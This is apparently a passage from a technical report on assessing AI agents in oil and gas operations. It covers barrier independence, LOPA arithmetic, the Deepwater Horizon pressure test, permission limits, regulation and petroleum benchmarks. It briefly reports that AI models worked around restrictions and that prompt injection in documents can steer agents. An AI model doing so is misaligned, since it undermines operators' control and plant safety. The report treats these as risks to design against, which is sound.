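Monitoring systems from different suppliers can also agree on a wrong reading. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling describes two monitoring systems on the rig. Transocean, the rig's owner, used Hitec, and BP hired a Halliburton subsidiary to provide independent monitoring with Sperry-Sun. The two displays looked different, but Sperry-Sun took its drill pipe pressure, tank volumes and several other readings from Hitec's sensors.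 If one of those sensors had failed, both displays would have shown the same wrong number. The systems had separate meters for the flow out of the well, but Sperry-Sun's meter could not register fluid that the crew sent overboard. The two flow readings could therefore differ even when both meters were working correctly.

Drift is a change in data, equipment or the model itself that makes a system less accurate after release. For example, a sensor ages, a field produces more water than it used to, or a supplier updates the language model. Each day's output may look normal. People usually find drift by comparing predictions with what happened later, which is difficult if nobody saved the predictions.

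The ratings below are judgements based on how each failure works. Measured error rates exist only for particular tasks in simulation, drilling and production, and they don't cover all six failures.

| Failure mode | Severity | Speed | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible but wrong output | Depends on the use; as bad as a blowout if it sets the mud weight | As fast as someone acts on it | Hard without a second way of getting the answer |
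| Stale or mislabelled data | Same range as above | Same as above | Fairly easy if the output shows the source, date and unit; hard otherwise |
| Right answer to the wrong question | Mostly financial; serious if the agent dropped a safety limit | Months in planning, minutes in control | Hard for a physics check; easier for the person who asked |
| Common-cause failure with a barrier | Highest, because the protection fails when people need it | Can lie hidden for years, then matter within minutes | Hard during operation; easier on the design drawings |
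| Conflicting systems | Moderate to high | Seconds to minutes in closed loop | Easy if one screen shows both; hard otherwise |
| Drift | Grows with time | Usually weeks to years; sudden after a model update | Hard from day to day; easier from records of past predictions |

An approver with limited time should probably start with common-cause failures, because they can do the most damage and an engineer can find many of them before the agent is deployed. To find them, the engineer lists every sensor, network and computer that the agent uses and checks which of these each barrier also uses.

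### Putting numbers on the barriers

Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) roughly estimates how often an accident would happen despite all the layers of protection. The analyst multiplies the number of demands a year, meaning events that would cause an accident if nothing stopped them, by each layer's chance of failing. The following numbers are illustrative.

Suppose the pressure control on a separator fails once every ten years on average. An alarm sounds, and the operator fails to respond correctly 1 time in 10. The automatic trip then fails 1 time in 100.

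accidents per year = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

That is one accident in 10,000 years of operation. Now suppose the company adds an agent that adjusts the pressure using the same sensor as the operator's alarm. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the agent lets the pressure rise and the alarm stays silent. The operator has nothing to respond to, so that layer earns no credit:

0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001

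The accident is now ten times as likely, although the operator and the trip are as reliable as before.

An agent can also add risk without weakening any layer. If it saves energy by holding the pressure closer to the alarm limit, disturbances that used to stay within the limit will cross it and need a response. If these demands rise from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, the accident frequency becomes 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 a year, five times the original. Markussen and colleagues warn that developers must train an AI controller not to challenge the limits that trigger the safety functions, though their stated concern is unnecessary shutdowns.

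All these results depend on several assumptions:

- The trip has its own sensor, logic and valve, and shares nothing with the agent or the alarm.
- The operator has enough time to respond when the alarm works.
- If both layers fail, the accident always happens. Nothing else, such as a relief valve, prevents it.
- In the shared-sensor case, the faulty sensor is behind all the control failures.

The last assumption is the most pessimistic. If the shared sensor causes only 0.03 of the 0.1 failures a year and the operator's alarm works for the rest, the total is (0.03 × 1 × 0.01) + (0.07 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.00037, which is still nearly four times the original figure.

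*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance written after the Buncefield fuel depot explosion, strictly limits which layers an analyst may count. If a tank's gauge fails, the analyst may not rely on an alarm from that gauge. An alarm that runs through the ordinary control system can reduce the risk by a factor of ten at most. The same limit applies to an automatic trip that does not comply with the standard for safety instrumented systems. In the example above, the analyst could therefore credit such a trip with no better than 1 in 10, and the accident rate would be 0.001 even with an independent sensor.

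Under the British guidance, a protection layer must detect the hazard, decide what to do and act in time, without help from another layer. An agent that warns the operator of rising pressure does not meet this test, because its warning depends on the same operator who answers the alarm. If that operator is busy or mistaken, both the alarm and the warning fail. A supplier may still want to count the agent as an extra layer, so that the analyst can multiply by another 0.1 and claim one accident in 100,000 years. HSE found this kind of double counting in early LOPA studies of fuel tanks, along with optimistic human error rates and no allowance for common-cause failures.

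Agents that only give advice can also raise the accident rate. Companies may use an agent's maintenance advice to justify testing equipment less often, and Markussen and colleagues warn that dangerous faults would then stay hidden for longer. As a rule of thumb, the chance that a trip has a hidden fault when needed is proportional to the time between tests. Doubling that time would raise the trip's failure rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 50 and the accident rate to 0.0002.

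Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) doesn't work well for the reservoir forecast, because nobody has a reliable yearly rate for missing injectors and three reviewers who read the same summary are not three independent layers of protection. For paths that lead to an accident slowly, finding out which reviewer would look at the original data is more useful.

### How a crew explained away a failed test

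The 1 in 10 figure for the operator rests on treating a missed response as a kind of random fault. But on the Deepwater Horizon, where no AI agent was involved, the crew and BP's supervisors saw the warning, discussed it at length and explained it away.

A few hours before the blowout, the crew had cemented the well and was preparing to leave it for later completion. First it had to check that the cement was holding back the oil and gas. In a negative pressure test, the crew replaces some of the heavy mud with lighter seawater, lets the pressure in the drill pipe fall to zero and closes the pipe. Pressure that stays at zero means the cement is holding, while a rise means fluid is entering the well.

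In the National Commission's reconstruction, the drill pipe pressure started about 700 psi higher than it should have been, but apparently nobody had calculated the expected value. The crew could only get the pressure down to 260 psi, and it climbed back to 1,262 psi. They then noticed fluid leaking down past the rubber annular preventer and tightened it. The leak was a real fault that could have explained the odd readings up to that point, but it may also have made the later ones easier to dismiss.

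On the next attempt, the pressure did fall to zero, but about 15 barrels of fluid came out instead of the three to five that a calculation would have predicted. The pressure then climbed again, to 773 psi. After a third attempt, it rose to 1,400 psi, roughly what the reservoir would have produced with no cement in the well.

According to BP's witnesses, an experienced member of Transocean's crew attributed the 1,400 psi to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud pressed down on the closed rubber seal and passed pressure into the well below. He told BP's two supervisors that this happened all the time. A BP trainee asked about it and accepted the explanation, though he later agreed that it made no sense. Every industry expert the investigators consulted said that no such effect exists. Even if it did, releasing the pressure would have removed the effect.

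One supervisor still wanted another test, this time on the kill line, a separate pipe running down to the blowout preventer. The crew watched that line for 30 minutes and saw no pressure or flow, but the pressure in the drill pipe was still 1,400 psi. Since both pipes led to the same well, their pressures should have matched, and the mismatch should have stopped the job. Instead, the group accepted the kill line reading and disregarded the pressure on the drill pipe. The kill line may have been blocked, possibly by a thick fluid that BP had made from leftover materials and pumped into the well, partly to avoid disposing of them onshore.

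The details of the conversation are less certain than the pressures because several of the men involved died that night, BP's two supervisors declined to speak to the investigators, and Transocean disputes the BP accounts. But all parties now agree that the test showed the cement had failed. The National Academies also traced the accident to the decision to carry on despite the results of repeated tests.

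The crew began pumping out more of the mud at 8:02 p.m. With the cement leaking, the mud had to hold back the oil and gas, and by about 8:50 too little of it remained. Around that time, one of the supervisors spoke by phone to a BP engineer in Houston who had the well's data on his screen. The supervisor mentioned problems with the test but said the crew had resolved them, and the investigators found no sign that the engineer pursued the matter. He could have checked the recorded pressures, but he heard the crew's conclusion before he had any reason to look at them. The same can happen to a reviewer who reads an agent's summary before opening the data, or who never opens the data.

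A language model could make this worse, because it can produce a fluent explanation for almost any reading. The written test procedure that the investigators recommended would also help here. It would give the expected pressures and fluid volumes, the criteria for passing or failing, and instructions for dealing with odd readings. BP's team had none of these for the Macondo test. If an agent helps to interpret a safety test, the company should set the criteria before the test begins and prevent both the agent and the crew from changing them once the readings come in.

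## Setting limits on authority and meeting regulators' requirements

A pass mark that an agent can't change is one limit on its authority. An approver needs similar limits on everything else the agent can reach, as well as evidence that will satisfy a regulator. The limits come first, because nobody can properly test a system, or explain it to a regulator, before deciding what it may do.

### What an agent may read, write and command

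An agent may have permission to read, write or command. Reading means opening records or live measurements. Writing means creating or changing files, such as an input deck or a drilling plan. Commanding means making equipment do something, which includes changing a controller's set point. For each permission a developer requests, the approver can identify the worst wrong output it would allow, and refuse the permission if the agent can do its job without it.

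The simulation agent that left out a water injector needs to read the production history and write an input deck, but it doesn't need to overwrite the approved deck that other engineers use. If it saves its work in a separate folder, the mistake affects one forecast rather than every later forecast run from the shared deck.

An agent's commands need numerical limits. The invented separator described earlier runs at 50 bar, with an alarm at 60 and an automatic shutdown at 70. The company might let an agent request set points between 48 and 52 bar, in steps of no more than 0.5 bar every ten minutes. Moving from one end of that range to the other would take at least 70 minutes, which gives control room operators time to notice. The ordinary control system would still move the valve and would reject any request outside the range. The agent would have no access to the alarm limits, the shutdown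 settings or the bypasses.

A range limit can't detect a faulty sensor. If the sensor reads 50 bar while the vessel is at 58, a set point of 50 looks safe. The control system should compare the reading with a second sensor. If the two readings differ by more than a fixed amount, it should stop accepting the agent's requests and alert the operator.

The company has to enforce all of this in software the model can't alter. The model has to interpret a written instruction such as "never go above 52 bar", and it may not follow it on every run. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

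Limits outside the model also help against people who try to misuse it. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, and it can't reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from instructions in a document. Someone who can add a sentence to a contractor's report may therefore be able to steer an agent that later reads it. CISA lists this problem, known as prompt injection, among the security risks specific to AI.

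The harm a hostile document can cause depends on what the agent can do besides read it. An agent that only searches records might leave out a well or repeat a false figure. One that can also edit the drilling plan could make a harmful change to it, and one that can send email could send confidential data outside the company. Screening documents helps, but an approver should assume that a hostile one will eventually get through.

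Read access also carries some risk. CISA warns that network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety-related documents remain useful to attackers for a long time. Pressures and flow rates usually go out of date quickly, but if a supplier trains a model on them, the model may retain traces of them. The contract should state whether the supplier may train models on this data.

### The joint guidance on operational technology

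CISA, Australia's cyber agency and seven other agencies published their guidance on AI in OT in December 2025. It is voluntary. BP contributed to it, as did several companies that sell security products. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, who is responsible for the system at each stage of its life, and what staff need to learn.
2. Consider whether AI suits the job. An established tool may be enough, and the owner needs to know where its data go and what AI its suppliers have already built into their equipment.
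3. Establish governance and testing. Tests start on separate equipment and move to production only after the system has done well there.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes, so that people can follow what the system does and the plant can run without it.

A worked example under the second principle describes a fictional company considering AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The company's targets are 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs, and the only risk listed is that it might replace equipment too early. A missed failure would often be worse, so an approver who borrows the format should add a limit on the share of failures the system may miss, which the example lacks.

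The guidance's split between network levels, with predictive models mostly in the plant and language models mostly in the office, describes typical practice and doesn't prohibit anything. But CISA does say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and language models hallucinate.

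Shutting down a separator is plainly a safety decision. Choosing a mud weight is harder to classify, because an engineer does it during planning and there may be hours to correct an error. But the mud is the first barrier against a kick, so the cautious reading is that a language model may collect the evidence while an engineer chooses the weight, using a calculation that someone has checked.

CISA recommends a "push" arrangement for data, in which the plant's network sends selected measurements to a staging area, over a one-way link where possible, and the AI system reads them there. If the AI system could instead log in to the plant's network whenever it needed something, anyone who took over the AI system would have a way into the plant.

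The push arrangement can delay the data. In the hypothetical kick described earlier, the crew had seven minutes to react. If the exported data reached an agent two minutes late, a crew that waited for the agent's warning would have five minutes. An agent working on exported data can help plan mud weights, but the crew still needs a kick alarm on the rig.

An agent that controls set points can't work this way, because its commands have to reach the plant. CISA advises companies to limit AI control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators know about them. Where AI does change the control logic, the guidance suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person steps in. Aramco's closed-loop agents at Fadhili don't necessarily conflict with this advice, since they are reinforcement-learning controllers,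 and Yokogawa said the plant's safety functions still applied. But they need stronger evidence than an assistant on the office network does.

Every AI-enabled process also needs a fallback. CISA wants companies to set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to write the steps for bypassing the AI into their emergency procedures. Contracts should let the operator switch off AI features and require the supplier to disclose any sign that the system can give improper advice. The log should record actions under the agent's own identity, because if the agent shares an engineer's login, an investigator may be unable to tell who changed a set point.

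### Permissions for four agents

The table applies these ideas to four common kinds of agent. It is a starting point for a typical company, and no regulator has prescribed it. The network levels come from the Purdue model.

| Agent | Network level | May read | May write | May command | Limits outside the model | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records search | 4 | Copies of well records that the person asking is allowed to see | Answers with sources | Nothing | Read-only database account; no outgoing email; no route into the plant | The engineer searches the records directly |
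| Simulation | 4 | Approved reservoir models and production history | New input decks in a separate workspace | Simulator runs, up to a fixed computing budget | No write access to the approved model; an engineer must accept any replacement | The last approved model |
| Drilling advice | 4, on data pushed from the rig | The well plan, survey data and rig measurements with their times | Recommendations with the data behind them | Nothing | No connection to pumps, rig controls or alarm settings; software blocks advice based on old data | The approved drilling programme and the crew's own calculations |
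| Set-point control | 2 or 3 | Only the measurements the task needs, plus a second sensor for checks | Its own log | Named set points, within a fixed range and rate of change | The control system rejects everything else; no access to alarms, trips or bypasses | Fixed set points under ordinary control; the operator can disconnect the agent in one step |

The records agent's read permissions are easy to get wrong, even though it looks the safest of the four agents. Developers often give an agent one account that can open everything. An employee who isn't allowed to see a partner's confidential well data can then get it by asking the agent. The software should check the employee's permissions on every request.

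An agent can also gain influence when another agent uses its output. Suppose the drilling agent takes pore pressures from the records agent's answers. The records agent still can't command anything, but an error in its answer, or an instruction hidden in an old report, can now affect the mud weight. The approver should review connected agents as one system and base the review on the most serious outcome any of them can influence.

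Each row in the table describes one approved version. If the company later connects the drilling agent to the rig's pumps, the agent moves to the bottom row and needs new tests.

### How Norway regulates new technology

Havtil, Norway's regulator, has no separate rules for AI. Its regulations set the result a company must achieve and mostly leave the method open, so they apply to AI agents as well as to conventional equipment such as valves. *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), a Havtil memorandum to operators, rig owners and onshore plants, goes through the existing regulations and gives examples of how each one applies to AI. Havtil wrote it partly because its auditors often met decision-makers who knew little about how the rules cover AI.

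Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work at the Norwegian regulator Havtil, explain that since 2015 the regulations have explicitly defined risk as the consequences of an activity "with associated uncertainty". Many companies still calculate risk only as probability multiplied by consequence. That works tolerably well for equipment with a long record, but it hides how little evidence may support the probability.

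Suppose two kick detectors each miss an estimated 1 kick in 100. The first estimate comes from 20 years of records from many wells, and the second comes from a test in which the detector missed one of 100 simulated kicks. Even if the simulated kicks were perfectly realistic, that test result would be consistent with a true miss rate of nearly 1 in 20 at the 95 percent confidence level. If the simulator left out some kinds of kick, the true rate could be higher still. The detectors therefore have the same estimated miss rate but different risks under the Norwegian definition.

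If a company knows too little about a solution's effects, Section 11 of Norway's Framework Regulations requires it to choose solutions that reduce the uncertainty. For the second detector, that could mean running it beside the existing alarm for a year, or choosing a simpler detector whose failures engineers already understand. Havtil considers the knowledge base for AI in safety-related systems so limited that the precautionary principle should apply. Companies had reported no AI incidents to it by 2025.

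Section 5 of the Management Regulations requires barriers that can identify dangerous conditions, make accidents less likely and limit harm. Where a company needs more than one barrier, they must be sufficiently independent of each other, and staff must know what each barrier is for and how well it has to perform. Havtil applies the same standards of reliability, availability and independence to AI that forms part of a barrier. Fire and gas detection, emergency shutdown and process safety systems must still work independently of other systems, even if they include AI.

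Some in the industry would like to go further. Lootz and colleagues quote the chief executive of a major operator on the Norwegian shelf, who wanted AI to monitor safety barriers. He argued that programmers write a fixed logic for each barrier, while one AI agent could handle thousands of them. This could be useful as additional monitoring. But if the barriers came to depend on the agent, thousands of separate protections would share a single point of failure.

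### Qualification under section 9

Technology qualification is documented evidence that a new technology meets stated requirements under its real conditions of use. Section 9 of the Facilities Regulations requires it offshore, and a matching section covers onshore plants. The company must set criteria for development, testing and use that represent the relevant conditions, and the tests must show that the technology can meet the safety requirements.

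A company that writes its criteria after seeing the results can choose ones that the system happens to pass, so the criteria need to come first. Lootz and colleagues start even earlier, with a description of where the system will work, who will use it and what could go wrong. An accuracy figure means little to a regulator until the company has settled those points.

Havtil's memorandum adds that the tests must cover faults, hazards and accidents as well as normal operation, and should measure how people and the system perform together. A slide presentation by Bergh, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*, describes a suitable test case, in which a company uses AI to detect kicks and respond with a series of commands. The training data contain too few rare cases, and the system fails to recognise a kick because the combination of readings was absent from those data. A test set for such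 a system would need kicks that are hard to detect, such as those in which gas dissolves in oil-based mud and at first barely raises the level in the tanks.

Section 9 refers companies to DNV-RP-A203, DNV's recommended practice for technology qualification. The company first specifies what the technology must do and under what conditions. It then breaks the technology into parts and rates each one by how proven it is and how familiar its application is, from category 1 (no new technical uncertainty) to category 4 (demanding new challenges). Engineers work out how the new parts could fail, plan and run tests or analyses for those failures, and compare the results with the original requirements. If a part falls short, they change the design or narrow its permitted use.

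Dividing a system into parts is useful for agents. In a drilling-advice agent, the formula for mud pressure is old and the database is ordinary software. The new part is a language model that chooses which pressure test to trust. A company would miss this if it rated the whole agent as "standard software with an AI feature". If it rated everything as new, it would spend much of its testing budget on the old formula.

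Qualification works best when the design stays fixed, which is a weakness here. Lootz and colleagues point out that traditional hazards stay fairly stable once a company has dealt with them, whereas AI needs continuous monitoring for drift. They also found that some suppliers didn't always tell buyers about updates or document which model version was in use. This is another reason to tie an approval to a named model version.

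Havtil can also ask companies for documentation of the data in an AI system and of its training, testing and validation. Under its memorandum, companies need this documentation whether they built the system or bought it, so a buyer can't refuse because the supplier keeps the details secret. Companies must also state the assumptions behind a decision so that others can follow them up, which would help with the buried planning assumptions discussed earlier. They must give employees and their representatives a chance to take part when AI affects safety or changes how people work.

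### What Havtil found in practice

Lootz and colleagues drew on audits, meetings and studies since 2018. They met developers and managers who didn't know that Norwegian rules require companies to qualify new technology before using it. In Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, Lootz says that many developers from other industries have limited knowledge of these requirements and of how the oil industry manages risks and barriers. Some projects brought in operators late, or asked them only about normal operation. Risk assessments tended to cover one AI system at a time, although a driller's cabin contains several systems and the people who use them. Many companies relied on a person to step in if the AI failed.

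The inspectors also met AI developers who understood major accidents and risk management well and were keen to qualify their systems before release. Developers disagreed about assistants that answer questions from company documents. Some thought highly of them, while others strongly opposed using them in high-risk work because an invented detail or a small change in wording could distort safety information.

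Lootz and colleagues don't report how many projects fell into each group, and auditors may spend more time on projects that worry them, so the paper can't show how common the problem is. Their paper does show that an approver can't take knowledge of section 9 for granted. A simple check is to ask the developer for the qualification criteria and the date the team wrote them.

### Does the EU AI Act treat offshore AI as high-risk?

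Lootz and colleagues expect AI in the offshore industry to count as "high-risk" under the EU AI Act, because the Act's definition of critical infrastructure includes energy production, transport and distribution. Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems, whose suppliers must, among other things, manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

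The wording of the EU AI Act is narrower than Havtil's expectation. Annex III lists "safety components" used to manage or operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity, but the list does not include oil (European Union, 2024).

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) narrow the high-risk category further. To qualify, an AI system must directly protect the infrastructure against physical harm, serve one of the listed sectors, and be used by an organisation that an EU country has designated as a critical entity. Gas supply includes producing, refining and treating natural gas, but a footnote excludes the oil sector, including production, refining, storage and pipelines.

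Under this draft, an AI system that triggers a safe shutdown at a designated gas plant would probably be high-risk, but the same software on an oil platform would not be, at least under Annex III. A field-planning agent would fall outside the high-risk category because it only informs people. An energy-saving controller would also fall outside it, as long as it has no protective function of its own. Many fields produce both oil and gas, and the draft's only gas example, a predictive maintenance tool for a pipeline, doesn't show how to classify systems at those fields.

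The pipeline example is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the European Commission's draft, which counts detecting worn parts as a safety function if neglecting them could directly cause harm. The Commission places the pipeline tool outside the high-risk class because other safety systems work independently of it. That independence seems to be the deciding factor, so a company that relies on this exemption should be able to prove that its other safety systems are independent. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that human involvement does not prevent a high-risk classification, so a company can't avoid one by adding a human approver.

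Havtil's expectation therefore looks too broad for oil production and for most advisory agents, though it may hold for protective AI in gas production. Lootz and colleagues wrote before the draft appeared, and the draft doesn't settle the matter. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. AI can also count as high-risk by a second route, if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The 2024 Act's list of product laws includes those on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres, both common on oil and gas plants.

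The classification is a poor guide to danger because it is based on a system's intended purpose rather than on what the system can affect. Under the draft, an energy-saving agent could count as an optimisation tool even if, as in the earlier calculation, it made an accident five times as likely by holding a separator closer to its alarm limit.

Companies have some time before the high-risk rules apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, gives the current dates:

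| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Systems in use before December 2027 are exempt from the Annex III duties unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). An operator that later replaces the language model in its agent would need legal advice on whether that counts as a significant change.

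Norway is not in the EU but adopts EU laws of this kind through the European Economic Area agreement, so a company on the Norwegian shelf has to check when they take effect in Norwegian law. Havtil's own rules already apply.

### British and American offshore rules

Britain regulates the installation as a whole. Under its 2015 safety case regulations, the company responsible for an offshore installation must show how it controls major accident hazards, and the regulator must accept that case before the installation operates. The regulator must also accept any material change to the case, and an independent verifier examines the safety-critical equipment. An agent that controls pressure in a separator might well affect the case, but one that searches old well reports hardly would. *UK examines AI in workplace safety* (HSE Review, 2025) describes a report by the regulator, HSE, on how companies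 use AI. The report draws on about 250 case studies, some of which involve the control of process plant.

The American offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, relies more on detailed requirements, such as those for blowout preventers and their testing. A company that wants to use different procedures or equipment needs the bureau's approval and must show that the alternative is at least as safe. Operators must also run a safety management system that includes hazard analysis and a formal review of changes to equipment or operating procedures. An operator could introduce an AI agent through that review without submitting a full safety case, so it matters a great deal whether the operator recognises a new set of permissions as a change.

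## Testing assistants that answer questions and search well records

Once a company has decided what an agent may do, it must test how well the agent does it. The most common kind of agent, an assistant that answers technical questions and searches the company's files, is also one of the least powerful. A supplier may cite its model's score on a petroleum engineering exam to support such a product. The score is reasonable evidence that the model can answer questions about the subject, but weak evidence that the assistant will find the right record.

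### Two petroleum examinations

*PetroBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,200 questions from university examinations, textbook exercises, professional qualification tests and online documents. Production, reservoir and drilling engineering each have 400 questions, with 100 each of multiple-choice, true-or-false, definition and short-answer questions. Software scored candidate questions for clarity, relevance and repetition, and dropped the worst. When several models missed the same multiple-choice or true-or-false question, specialists checked whether the answer key was wrong.

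The table gives most of the results for the eight models tested.

| Model | Multiple choice, all subjects | Multiple choice, drilling only | True or false | Short answers (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.3% | 65% | 70.3% | 7.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.3% | 56% | 74.3% | 8.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.7% | 42% | 70.3% | 8.18 |
| Doubao-Seed 1.8 | 48.0% | 39% | 66.7% | 7.10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 44.7% | 23% | 64.0% | 7.33 |
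| Qwen3-Max | 43.3% | 40% | 65.7% | 7.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.7% | 30% | 61.0% | 7.74 |
| Grok 4.2 | 28.0% | 11% | 63.3% | 8.18 |

A model could get half of the true-or-false questions right by guessing, so those scores are less impressive than they look. Scores were lowest on the drilling multiple-choice questions, averaging 38 percent compared with roughly 55 percent in the other two subjects. Wang and colleagues think general training text rarely includes the tool parameters, operating codes and industry standards that these questions cover.

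Some of the published scores may be unreliable. Grok 4.2 got only 11 of 100 multiple-choice drilling questions right but tied for first place on short answers. Wang and colleagues attribute the low score to over-analysis of the options. If the questions have four options, though, guessing would get about 25 right, so the test may also have collected the model's answers incorrectly. GPT-5.4's marks in the three subjects add up to 141, but its published total is 125. A total of 141 would move it from seventh place to fifth.

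Two AI models marked the short answers out of 10. They gave the human-written reference answers 6.47, a lower score than any of the eight tested models received. The markers also read the models' reasoning, which the reference answers didn't include. A model's score of 8.18 therefore doesn't show that it answers better than an engineer.

*FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (Ermilov, 2026) contains 505 questions, only 24 of which concern drilling. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions based on two textbooks and some open course material, and Ermilov, a petrophysicist, reviewed them without a second expert. Of the 72 models tested in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro came first with 504 correct answers (99.8 percent). GLM-4.7 got 98.6 percent, GPT-5.2 97.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 97.0, while a small Llama model came last with 57.6. The models did worst in petrophysics, which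 works out the properties of rock and fluids from measurements in the well, averaging 87.5 percent.

The correct option is the longest one in 43.2 percent of the questions, so someone who knew no geology could score better than random guessing by always picking the longest answer. Ermilov had already reduced this share from more than 55 percent.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.8 percent on FormationEval's multiple-choice questions and 62.3 percent on PetroBench's. FormationEval mostly tests textbook concepts, while PetroBench tests more exact facts, which may explain much of the gap. Either score alone could give a buyer a very misleading picture of the model.

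The models may also have seen some of the material in training. PetroBench draws on examinations and online documents, and Wang and colleagues report no check for this. Ermilov told GPT-5.2 not to copy sentences and labelled each question with an estimated risk, but nobody outside the model developers can compare the questions with the training data. Both sets of results also predate GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and newer generations have followed those models. Companies can test newer models on Ermilov's questions, since the questions and code are public, but the best model in his test missed only one question, so the test can show little further improvement.

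### An agent that searches drilling records

Lu's TADI, the twelve-tool agent introduced earlier, has to find evidence before it can answer. Its data include 1,759 daily drilling reports from the Volve field, 15,634 production records and selected rig measurements.

Lu first had to make the data from these sources consistent. Well names contain slashes and hyphens in one source, start with "NO" in another, and contain underscores in a third. Some speeds are in metres per second and need converting to metres per hour. Missing values appear as numbers such as -999.99, which can distort results without anyone noticing. For example, if one of 1,000 drilling speeds were -999.99 and the rest were 20 metres per hour, the average would be about 19, which looks normal.

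In one recorded run, the task was to identify the main drilling phases of well 15/9-F-11 T2. The model first called a tool that divides a well into phases by hole diameter. The tool returned the dates and depths of three phases, with diameters of 26, 17.5 and 8.5 inches. The model then used those dates in three more calls, one per phase, to fetch text from the daily reports. Finally, it wrote an answer under six required headings, with measurements and dated quotations.

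The answer wrongly gives 2,907 metres as the starting depth of the 8.5-inch section. According to the report it quotes as evidence, the crew began drilling that hole at 2,577 metres and reached 2,907 later. The tool probably took the depth from the end of the first day. Lu presents the run as a success, and an engineer who saw the quotation under the answer might well assume that it supported the number.

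Lu's proposed scoring method would not catch this either. The "Evidence Grounding Score" is

score = (M + Q + S/6) / 3

where M is 1 if the answer contains a measurement with a unit, Q is 1 if it contains an attributed quotation, and S is the number of required headings present. The answer about drilling phases gets (1 + 1 + 6/6) / 3 = 1, the maximum. An answer about the wrong well could get the same score. Lu says that the score is no substitute for human judgment of correctness. Lu also wrote 130 test questions, but has not yet had experts score the answers, so TADI has no measured error rate.

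Lu lists several ways the agent fails. It can mistake "kick off", which means starting to drill in a new direction, for a kick. If a question doesn't specify a wellbore, the agent states an assumption instead of asking. Errors can build up in calculations with several steps. A request for report text can return at most 15 daily summaries, so it can't return all 53 reports for well 15/9-F-11 T2.

TADI can also rank wells by risk, using a formula:

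risk = 5 × well-control codes + 3 × severe comments + 2 × mentions of fishing + 0.05 × other interruptions + 1 if the well has perforations

Fishing means recovering equipment lost in the well, and perforations are the holes that let oil into the casing. Lu chose the weights by engineering judgment and reports no test of them against what happened in other wells. Under this formula, 100 routine interruptions count as much as one well-control event. Because the formula adds up events, a well with 165 reports will tend to look riskier than one with 17, even if its operations went equally well. An assistant that shows such a ranking should also show the weights.

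### From subject knowledge to the right record

A model that passes an examination can still search badly. In *A Virtual Member of a Community of Practice*, Boden, Eckroth and colleagues (2026) describe ATHENA, an assistant they built for the Society of Petroleum Engineers. It rewords each question in about five ways and can filter the records by location, topic and type. On a set of well-planning tasks, it found the right documents with an accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.59 for a keyword search.

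Many assistants pass only the ten or so passages closest to the query to the model. That can't work for a request such as "list every time this well lost mud into the rock last year", because the answer may be spread over hundreds of daily reports. The search assistant ATHENA has a separate agent that reads all the candidate documents in batches. In a test by Boden and colleagues, 13 people without petroleum engineering expertise averaged 85.8 out of 100 with ATHENA and 27.2 with another search assistant. Half the tasks required collecting information from many documents, which ATHENA was designed for, so the gap would probably be smaller on simple lookups.

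Drawings are harder still to search. In *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents*, Taiwo and Yusoff (2026) ran 60 queries on 60 documents from their employer, Nigeria LNG, and had people grade the retrieved passages. A query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is ranked first, 0.5 if it is ranked second, and so on. The best method averaged 0.644 overall but only 0.106 on piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show how pipes, valves and instruments connect. Taiwo and Yusoff note that the small number of diagrams also limited the possible score. Even so, a company should not rely on a text search to find a valve on a drawing.

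An assistant may also retrieve the wrong revision of the right document. Successive versions are nearly identical, so a similarity search often returns several of them. Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025), in *VersionRAG*, tested this on software manuals and amended British laws. With ordinary retrieval, 34 to 58 percent of answers were correct on the manuals, depending on the model, and 21 to 26 percent on the laws. For one model, a filter that first identified the document and version raised accuracy on the manuals from 40.5 to 85.5 percent. The tests did not include oil and gas documents, but drilling programmes and operating procedures also go through many similar revisions. The filter needs a reliable version label on every file, and a company can check whether its files have one before it buys an assistant.

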